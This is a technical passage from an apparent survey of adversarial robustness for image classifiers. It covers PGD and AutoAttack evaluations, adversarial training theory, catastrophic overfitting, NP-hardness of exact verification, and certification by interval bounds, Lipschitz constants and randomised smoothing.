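3. Add α sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and every pixel of x + δ to its valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

The method is called "projected" because clipping moves a point outside the cube to the nearest point inside. Using the gradient's sign instead of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, since every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α.

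A large step can jump over a maximum. With α = 0.15, the attack on the tent function moves from the original input, −0.2, to −0.05, then to 0.1, and then alternates between those two points, so the best value it finds is 0.95. If α is 2ε or more, every move ends on a face or corner of the cube, so the attack never searches the interior. Very small steps may not reach a distant maximum. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4, less than the cube's width of 0.6.

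Restarts help when the gradient at the starting point gives no useful direction. On the tent function, a tenth of random starts fall between −1.2 and −1, where the slope is zero and the attack never moves, so two independent starts both fail only 1% of the time. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 91.8% to 89.3%.

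The value of extra steps depends on how the network was trained. These are Mądry and colleagues' accuracies for three copies of a wide CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | No attack | One sign step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

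To see whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the cube. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist, and random restarts would be unlikely to find a maximum that PGD reaches only from starting points in a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional cube.

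### Why evaluations combine several attacks

Every attack gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. The perturbation it returns is inside the cube, so the worst case is at least that bad, but it may be worse, and only a proof can rule that out. Likewise, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound on the flipping radius.

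An attack can fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, Cevher gives the example of a dog picture and two possible perturbations. Under the first, the network assigns probability 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, so it misclassifies the picture. Under the second, it assigns 0.26 to dog, 0.24 to cat and 0.25 to each of two other classes, so its answer is still dog. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is lower under the second perturbation, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the second and misses the error.

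The remedy is to maximise the margin, which is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. The attacker does this for each rival class and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest margin. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* states that an exact solution to this problem causes a misclassification whenever any allowed perturbation can. With ten classes, this takes nine maximisations instead of one.

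An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients are of little use to the attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A flat region like the one at the edge of the tent function causes this.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks to reduce these risks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these tries to push the image into specific wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Researchers don't have to tune the attacks for each network, so they can't accidentally overstate a defence's robustness by tuning them badly.

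The extra attacks, FAB and Square Attack, sometimes add little. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that they changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points once both PGD versions had run. They are included mainly in case gradient attacks fail on a network.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training also needs the gradient, with respect to the weights θ, of the worst-case loss φ(θ), which is the maximum in the inner problem. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, makes it possible to compute this gradient in many cases, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

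Suppose that L is differentiable in θ and that its gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then as the weights move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst perturbations δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y).

If there is only one worst perturbation, δ*, the gradient of φ is ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y). Training can then find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights as if x + δ* were an ordinary training image.

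For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and its gradient with respect to w is yx − ε sign(w) when no weight is zero. Fixing δ at the worst-case perturbation, −ε y sign(w), and differentiating y w·(x + δ) with respect to w gives the same gradient.

Mądry and colleagues went further and stated, as a corollary, that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers φ, even when there are several worst perturbations. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. The simplest counterexample, in Cevher's slides, has one weight θ and the loss θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ maximises the loss, and picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A step of any size against that gradient makes θ negative, so |θ| rises.

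No step could have helped there, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. With a second weight b, a step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. If the loss is 2aδ + b, the worst-case loss is 2|a| + b. At a = 0, the perturbation δ = 1 gives the gradient (2, 1), and a step of size η against it raises the worst-case loss by 4η − η = 3η. Averaging the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (0, 1), and a step against this average lowers b alone, which reduces the worst-case loss by η.

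The corollary's proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and wrongly concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That holds for differentiable functions, but φ can have a sharp crease where several perturbations tie for worst, and there it can rise in both directions. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, therefore collects several strong perturbations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method then searches for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

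Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties can cause the same problem. With a = 0.01 in the example above, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and Danskin's theorem applies, but any step with η above about 0.013 still raises the worst-case loss. PGD restarts find distant perturbations with similar losses, which suggests that near-ties are common.

PGD is also not guaranteed to find the maximum, so, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so training on it makes progress against an attacker restricted to that set. This is a weaker guarantee than the one they wanted. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption, though only at the boundaries between linear regions.

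In practice, these objections have mattered less than the theory suggests. Latorre and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. Early in training, their method gained robustness faster than PGD training. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they say current theory can't explain why.

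Adversarial training may never converge, even when the attacker finds the worst perturbation exactly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove this for a linear classifier in a game where attacker and defender take turns playing their best response. Yet the game has a unique equilibrium, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

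### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD slows training because every batch of images needs several extra gradient computations. Training on a single sign step is much faster, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack but loses its robustness to longer attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network trained on one-step attacks shows the same pattern. It was more accurate on sign-step images (95.1%) than on unaltered ones (90.3%), and its accuracy under PGD was zero.

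Pan recorded the collapse while training a ResNet18 image network on CIFAR-10 with sign steps at 8/255. In a single pass through the training data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, and most of the fall happened over about 75 batches. In another window of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction, which is 1 when they coincide, fell from 0.82 to zero.

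The sign step had stopped approximating the worst perturbation. The tent function shows how this can happen, since a network that looks safe at the end of the step can be vulnerable partway along it. A three-step attack didn't reveal the problem either. After the collapse, accuracy under that attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack succeeded.

Pan attributes the collapse in robustness to the weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along straight lines from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss hardly changes, minimizing it does little to reverse the drift.

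The fix is therefore to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a modified one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, only one of the four triggered a reset, and four successes are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain sign-step training, because the running average drifts there too. It also requires accuracy under PGD to fall when the model collapses, and in one run that accuracy stayed high on the held-out images after robustness on the test images had disappeared.

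## How hard is it to find the exact worst perturbation?

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, and nobody knows a method that always finds it quickly. A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why. Let a₁, …, a_k be the rows of a matrix A, and suppose a perturbation δ raises the score by

f(δ) = |a₁·δ| + … + |a_k·δ| = ‖Aδ‖₁.

Two ReLU units produce each term, because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). The function is convex, so some corner of the cube is a worst case. Each corner is ε times a vector s whose entries are all +1 or −1, which gives

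max f(δ) = ε · max ‖As‖₁ = ε‖A‖∞→1.

This is the infinity-to-1 norm, which also bounds the error of the first-order approximation.

With three coordinates, take

f(δ) = |δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + |δ₁ − δ₃|.

The cube has eight corners. The function f is zero at the two corners where all three coordinates agree. At each of the other six corners, one coordinate differs from the other two, so two terms equal 2ε and the third is zero. The maximum is therefore 4ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, the number of corners to check has 925 digits.

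This example can be restated as a graph problem, in which each coordinate is a point and each term |δᵢ − δⱼ| is an edge between two points. The signs at a corner split the points into two groups, and every edge between the groups adds 2ε to f. Finding the worst perturbation therefore means finding the split with the most edges between the groups, which is the maximum-cut problem. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

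A gradient attack can stop well short of the best cut. For four coordinates arranged in a ring, the objective is f = |δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + |δ₃ − δ₄| + |δ₄ − δ₁|. If PGD starts at (0.6, 0.5, −0.5, −0.6)ε and takes small steps, the first coordinate rises to ε and the last falls to −ε, but the middle two do not move because their gradient is zero. The attack stops at f = 4ε, where no small change increases f, although the corner (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) gives 8ε.

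### Maximum, flip and Lipschitz constant

Hardness theorems for neural networks concern three tasks. One is the inner problem, which is to find the maximum loss in the cube. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks when the perturbation ranges over a box. They credit the result essentially to Guy Katz and colleagues, who in 2017 translated 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r".

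*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact version of such a translation. Each input lies between 0 and 1 and stands for one variable, and each clause uses four ReLU units in a single hidden layer. The maximum of the network's output score over this box of inputs is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. With m clauses, the score can therefore reach m/3 only if all of them can be satisfied together. The box is an l-infinity cube with a budget of ½ around its centre, so finding the maximum is an instance of the inner problem with the score in place of the loss.

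A second task is to decide whether any perturbation in the cube makes the margin negative, which would flip the prediction. Computing the smallest margin answers this question. Conversely, testing whether the margin can fall below a series of different thresholds locates the minimum to any desired precision. A perturbation that flips the prediction is easy to check and proves that a flip is possible. A certificate has to prove that no such perturbation exists, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every network.

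Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, build on an earlier proof that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. This is because any such approximation would show whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide.

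The third task is to compute the l-infinity Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the score per unit of l-infinity change in the input. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest l1 norm of the gradient over all linear regions. It covers the whole input space, so a large value may come from a region far from any real image. Multiplying the constant by ε gives an upper bound on how much the score can change within l-infinity distance ε of any input. In the triangle example, the constant is 4 and the bound is exact at δ = 0.

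Froese and colleagues prove that computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it within any factor is NP-hard with two. They prove the second result by passing a network's score through one more ReLU unit. If the original score is never positive, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is positive, so any multiplicative approximation of it would be enough to determine whether the original score is ever positive.

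### A relaxation with a guarantee

The infinity-to-1 norm is easier to approximate than a general network's maximum. The method replaces the search over signs with a larger problem that computers can solve efficiently:

1. Write the l1 norm as a second choice of signs. The norm ‖A‖∞→1 is then the maximum of the sum of Aᵢⱼtᵢsⱼ over all i and j, where every tᵢ and sⱼ is +1 or −1.
2. Replace each sign with a unit vector, and each product tᵢsⱼ with an inner product uᵢ·vⱼ. A sign is a unit vector in one dimension, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise.
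3. Collect the inner products of all these vectors in a matrix X. The objective is linear in X, the diagonal entries are all 1, and X must be positive semidefinite, which is the condition for a symmetric matrix to be a table of inner products.

The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time to any chosen precision. For the triangle, the best arrangement puts three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Each pair is √3 apart, so the relaxed maximum is 3√3, about 5.20, while the true maximum is 4. For the ring of four, the relaxed maximum is 8, which equals the true maximum.

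Grothendieck's inequality, a result from functional analysis, shows that the relaxed value is at most K_G times the true value, where K_G is a constant that is the same for matrices of every size. The exact value of K_G is unknown, but it is below 1.783.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, extend this guarantee to Lipschitz constants. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of contributions from the active ReLU units. Wang et al. maximise the l1 norm of that sum over every on/off combination of the units. They write each on/off value as (t + 1)/2, with t = ±1, and add one extra ±1 variable, which turns the problem into computing an infinity-to-1 norm. The semidefinite program then gives an upper bound that is at most 1.783 times this maximum.

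This factor applies to the *formal* Lipschitz constant, which assumes that the units switch on and off independently. In a real network, some combinations never occur. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but its formal constant is 2 because it includes the impossible case in which both units are on. The formal constant is never below the true one, but the factor of 1.783 does not limit the gap between them.

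Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise MNIST digits. They compared the semidefinite bound with the largest gradient norm at 200,000 sampled inputs, which is a lower bound on the true constant:

| Network | Largest sampled gradient norm | Formal constant, by enumeration | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 |
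| One hidden layer, 256 units | 306.98 | Too slow | 425.04 |
| Eight layers, 64 units in each hidden layer | 1,130.6 | Too slow | 8,327.2 |

In the smallest network, the sampled value matches the formal constant, so the formal and true constants are equal and the semidefinite bound is about 6% too high. With 256 units, the bound is at most 1.38 times the true constant. For the eight-layer network, the bound comes from an extension of the method that has no proven approximation factor. It is 7.4 times the sampled value, a gap that could come from a loose bound, steep regions that the sampling missed, or both.

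### Do special cases escape?

These theorems are about the hardest networks of each size, with any number of inputs. Several papers from 2026 examine whether a natural restriction makes the problem easy.

When a network with one hidden layer has few inputs, an algorithm can find the exact worst perturbation by solving a linear program in each of the network's linear regions. With n hidden units and d inputs, there are at most about n^d regions. For 100 units, this bound is about a million with three inputs and 10^20 with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Their lower bound applies to maximising the score over a box, and so to the l-infinity inner problem, as well as to computing the Lipschitz constant in every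 lp norm, including l-infinity.

The proof encodes a clique problem in a network with few inputs. Given a graph whose points have k colours, the task is to find k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a point of that colour. The score has a spike wherever an input's value matches a valid point, and another wherever the sum of two inputs matches the number assigned to an edge. The numbers are chosen so that each sum identifies a single pair of points. The maximum score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

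Soltanalian proves that exact verification over a box remains hard even when a little random noise is added to the network's weights. The theorem covers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias of a network whose original values lie between −1 and 1. No exact method can then have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Noise could have helped if hard cases depended on exact coincidences among the weights, which it would destroy. Similar reasoning explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite bad worst cases.

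The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish a list of m clauses that can all be satisfied together from one in which at most 90% can be. In the four-unit construction, the maxima in these two cases differ by at least m/30. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). The theorem still lets an adversary choose the starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that the problem is typically hard for trained networks.

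**Convex networks.** If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, the score is a convex function of the input. An attacker can then find the perturbation that lowers the score most in polynomial time, because this means minimising a convex function over a cube. Finding the perturbation that raises it most remains NP-hard, since the maximum-cut networks above are convex. The same networks show that the l-infinity Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute when d is large.

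A small d does help here. Froese and colleagues compute the l-infinity constant of a convex network by solving 2^d linear programs, one for each pattern of signs in the gradient. For 20 inputs that is about a million programs, however wide the network is. A small d helps less with the l2 norm. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the l2 constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer and every output weight equal to one. Under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1], it also rules out any algorithm whose running time is a function of d times a fixed power of the network's size.

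An attention head in a large language model works on text represented as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. It compares one token, the query, with the others through inner products, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the head's largest output along a given direction is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if each varies in a box and one is the query. The comparison has the form u·Qu′, where Q is a weight matrix, and its maximum over the two boxes is an infinity-to-1 norm.

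Approximating the worst case is also hard. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always give an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range, even for heads whose comparison score varies by only 1.12 to 2. But if the query is fixed, each comparison depends on one varying token, and Ataei reduces the exact worst case to a one-variable equation that takes polynomial time to solve. The difficulty also depends on the shape of the allowed set. When the two tokens vary in l2 balls centred at zero and the averaged vectors are fixed, the largest comparison score is the spectral norm of Q times the product of the two radii, which is easy to compute.

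### What exact solvers do

Exact solvers accept the risk of exponential running time in exchange for a definite answer. One approach is mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit computes y = relu(z), and a cheap preliminary bound shows that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The solver adds a variable a that is 0 or 1, and the constraints

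y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If the preliminary bound shows that z cannot change sign within the cube, the unit is linear there and does not need the variable a.

Branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers also use internally, picks a unit whose state is not yet fixed and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It then computes an upper bound on the damage a perturbation can do in each case. If damage up to that bound is too small to flip the prediction, the solver discards the case. Otherwise it splits the case again.

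Suppose the score in the triangle example has to rise by 4.5ε to flip the prediction. No attack can raise it by more than 4ε, but the semidefinite bound of 5.20ε is too loose to rule out a flip. A solver can split first on whether δ₁ or δ₂ is larger, then on whether δ₂ or δ₃ is larger. This settles the order of all three coordinates in two of the four cases, and the other two need one more split, which makes six cases in total. In each, f is linear and equals twice the gap between the largest and smallest coordinates, so it cannot exceed 4ε and the prediction cannot flip.

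With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, but a solver may need to check far fewer. A smaller budget usually leaves fewer units undecided, and a tight bound can rule out a case before the solver has split on every undecided unit. NP-hardness describes how running time grows on the worst networks of each size, so it does not predict the time for a particular network and budget. Even networks built to encode 3-SAT can be solvable exactly when they are small. Soltanalian generated 18 such networks from random formulas, each with 72 to 188 ReLU units, and a mixed-integer solver found the correct maximum every time. Competitions between verifiers have recorded continuing progress and large differences in difficulty between sets of networks.

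## How is the largest possible change in a network's output bounded?

Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case fall in the margin, but a certificate requires an upper bound that is smaller than the margin. If the upper bound is larger, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, but upper bounds can be quick to compute. Most methods replace the set of values a layer can take with a larger set that has a simpler shape, then look for the worst point in that set. The semidefinite relaxation in the previous section is one example, but the methods below are faster.

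### Interval propagation

The cheapest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it in terms of a centre c and a radius r for each layer. If the layer computes Wx + b, then

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the sign-step formula from linear classifiers, applied to one unit at a time. When every input has radius ε, the radius of a unit is ε times the l1 norm of its weights.

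A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns limits l and u into relu(l) and relu(u). The midpoint and half-width of the new interval are the centre and radius for the next layer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The certificate depends on differences between class scores, so bounding each score separately can make it too loose. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, and two classes have scores 3h + 1 and 3h. If we bound the scores separately, the first could be as low as 1 and the second as high as 3, which gives a lower bound of −2 on the margin, even though the true margin is 1 for every h. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, avoids this problem by including the subtraction in the last layer's weights before computing the bounds.

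The same kind of error arises inside the network, where no simple subtraction removes it. Let x₁ and x₂ vary between −ε and ε, and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, so it ranges from −2ε to 2ε. Interval propagation gives each hidden unit a radius of 2ε and the output a radius of 4ε. This bound is too wide because it includes the case where h₁ and h₂ both equal 2ε, which is impossible since h₁ reaches 2ε only if x₂ = ε and h₂ reaches it only if x₂ = −ε.

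Interval propagation can overestimate the output radius by a factor of d, the input dimension, after two layers. One example uses a d by d matrix whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d and whose rows are perpendicular. Each row has an l2 norm of one, so multiplying an input by the matrix and then by its transpose returns the original input, and the true radius is still ε. Interval propagation multiplies the radius by √d at each layer, which gives dε. Such a matrix exists for d = 3,072, the input dimension of CIFAR-10, so the bound there can be 3,072 times too large.

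### Linear relaxations

Tracking how each unit depends on the input gives a tighter bound. In the example, this means writing h₁ + h₂ as 2x₁ instead of adding the intervals for h₁ and h₂. The difficult case is an ambiguous ReLU, whose input z has limits l < 0 < u.

Over that range, the graph of y = relu(z) is a line with a bend at zero. The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

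The mixed-integer constraints in the previous section reduce to this triangle if the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1. Interval propagation instead allows every y from 0 to u, whatever z is. As Zhao explains, the relaxed set contains every combination of activations that the real network can produce, so if all the margins are positive throughout the relaxed set, they are also positive for the real network.

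To see the improvement, add ReLUs to the example, so that the output is relu(h₁) + relu(h₂). Both hidden values lie between −2ε and 2ε, and the upper edge of the triangle gives relu(h) ≤ h/2 + ε. Adding the two bounds gives

relu(h₁) + relu(h₂) ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The true maximum is 2ε. Interval propagation gives a bound of 4ε, and the relaxation lowers it to 3ε, removing half of the error. Splitting the problem according to the signs of h₁ and h₂ removes the rest. Modern complete verifiers do both, computing fast linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search.

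### Lipschitz certificates

Another approach uses the l-infinity Lipschitz constant K of the margin, the largest l1 norm of its gradient. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the margin m(x) changes at a rate of at most εK, so it cannot fall by more than εK in total. This gives

flipping radius ≥ m(x)/K.

For a linear classifier, K = ‖w‖₁ and the bound is exact. With several classes, the certificate uses the smallest ratio over the other classes, as in the linear case.

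The Lipschitz constant K is NP-hard to compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound on K. In l-infinity, the constant of an affine layer is the largest l1 norm of any row of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's constant is 1. A local constant can give a tighter bound than the global one because it takes the largest gradient norm only within the cube around x.

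The methods can be compared on a small network with the score

3 − relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

At (0, 0) and at (−5, 0) the score is 3. The table gives the budget up to which each method certifies a positive score:

| Method | At (0, 0) | At (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Interval propagation | 0.75 | 3.25 |
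| Linear relaxation | 1 | 3.5 |
| True flipping radius | 1.5 | 4 |

Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4. The gradient's l1 norm never exceeds 2, which makes the global constant exact at the origin. At (−5, 0), both ReLUs are off and stay off until the budget reaches 2.5, so the local constant is zero below that budget. Interval propagation also uses how far below zero the units start and is tighter than all three Lipschitz bounds at this input, but no method in the table is best at both inputs.

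Many architectures control the l2 Lipschitz constant instead, often with orthogonal layers, which preserve Euclidean length. This works well against l2 perturbations but poorly against l-infinity ones. The l1 norm of a gradient can be √d times its l2 norm, so a certified l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d.

Results in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) show how loose an l-infinity guarantee derived from an l2 certificate can be on CIFAR-10. The largest model certifies 42.5% of images at an l2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees robustness to l-infinity perturbations of up to 1.95/255 (the l2 radius divided by √3,072). The same model remains 68.8% accurate under an attack with a budget of 2/255, and a model trained specifically for l-infinity certificates reaches 62.7% certified accuracy at that budget.

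### Randomised smoothing

The factor √d is also the main obstacle for randomised smoothing, which can certify any classifier without examining its weights. The method runs the original classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The certificate therefore applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

The standard noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose the most common class has probability p > ½ under the noise. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

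r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a given shift δ, the original classifier that loses the most probability is one that returns the class on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. The shift lowers the class's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below r.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They also show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the original classifier was not trained on noisy images.

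The radius r must be at least ε√d, or 1.74, to cover the l-infinity cube with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If p = 0.99, this requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the same p requires a standard deviation of 5.2, which makes most of the picture unrecognisable.

### Can other noise do better?

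Gaussian noise is a natural choice for an l2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions would suit other norms. Three papers from 2020 report mostly negative results for l-infinity. Their scaling results assume that the input coordinates stay of order one as the input dimension d grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution at all. They require the guarantee to hold for every original classifier, at every input where the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a probability gap of more than γ. Under this assumption, the mean squared noise per coordinate must be at least

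(ε²d/800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

The proof treats the original classifier as a detector of shifts in the noise. If shifting the noise by some δ in the cube noticeably changed its distribution, a classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of every long shift. The cube contains at least d/2 perpendicular shifts with lengths of order ε√d, and the required widths combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

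The noise's standard deviation must therefore grow as √d for a fixed budget, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian l2 radius by √d is almost optimal. But the constant in the theorem is small. With γ = 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, the bound requires a root-mean-square noise of only 0.087 per coordinate on CIFAR-10, while the Gaussian certificate needs 2.58 if the top two classes have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The theorem therefore does not rule out certifying the same budget with much less noise at this image size.

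Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, narrow that room for a smaller class of distributions. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, and symmetric around zero with a continuous distribution. If the two leading classes have probabilities p₁ ≥ ½ and p₂, the largest l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify is at most

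σ/√(8d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

A classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates is enough to prove the bound. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while moving every coordinate by ε shifts the sum by εd. The shift therefore becomes as large as the noise when ε is of order σ/√d. At p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the bound is 7.07σ/√d and the Gaussian certificate is 2.33σ/√d, so no noise of this kind can certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius at the same σ.

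Uniform noise certifies a much smaller radius than Gaussian noise. If each coordinate's noise lies between −b and b, the certified radius is below 2b/d, however confident the classifier is. This is because when the noise cube is shifted slightly along every coordinate, the fraction of its volume that still overlaps the original shrinks exponentially with d. With b = 1, the limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.17/255, while Gaussian noise with the same variance certifies 6.2/255 when p = 0.99.

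*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares shapes of noise for a given set of perturbations, among symmetric densities whose level sets have the same volumes. The best density has level sets shaped like a "Wulff crystal", which is determined by the corners of the perturbation set. This result covers only inputs where the class probability is close to one half. For the l-infinity cube, the crystal's extent in a direction v is proportional to the average of |s·v| over all vectors s of plus and minus ones. That average lies between ‖v‖₂/√2 and ‖v‖₂, so the crystal is nearly round, which helps explain why Gaussian noise is hard to improve on.

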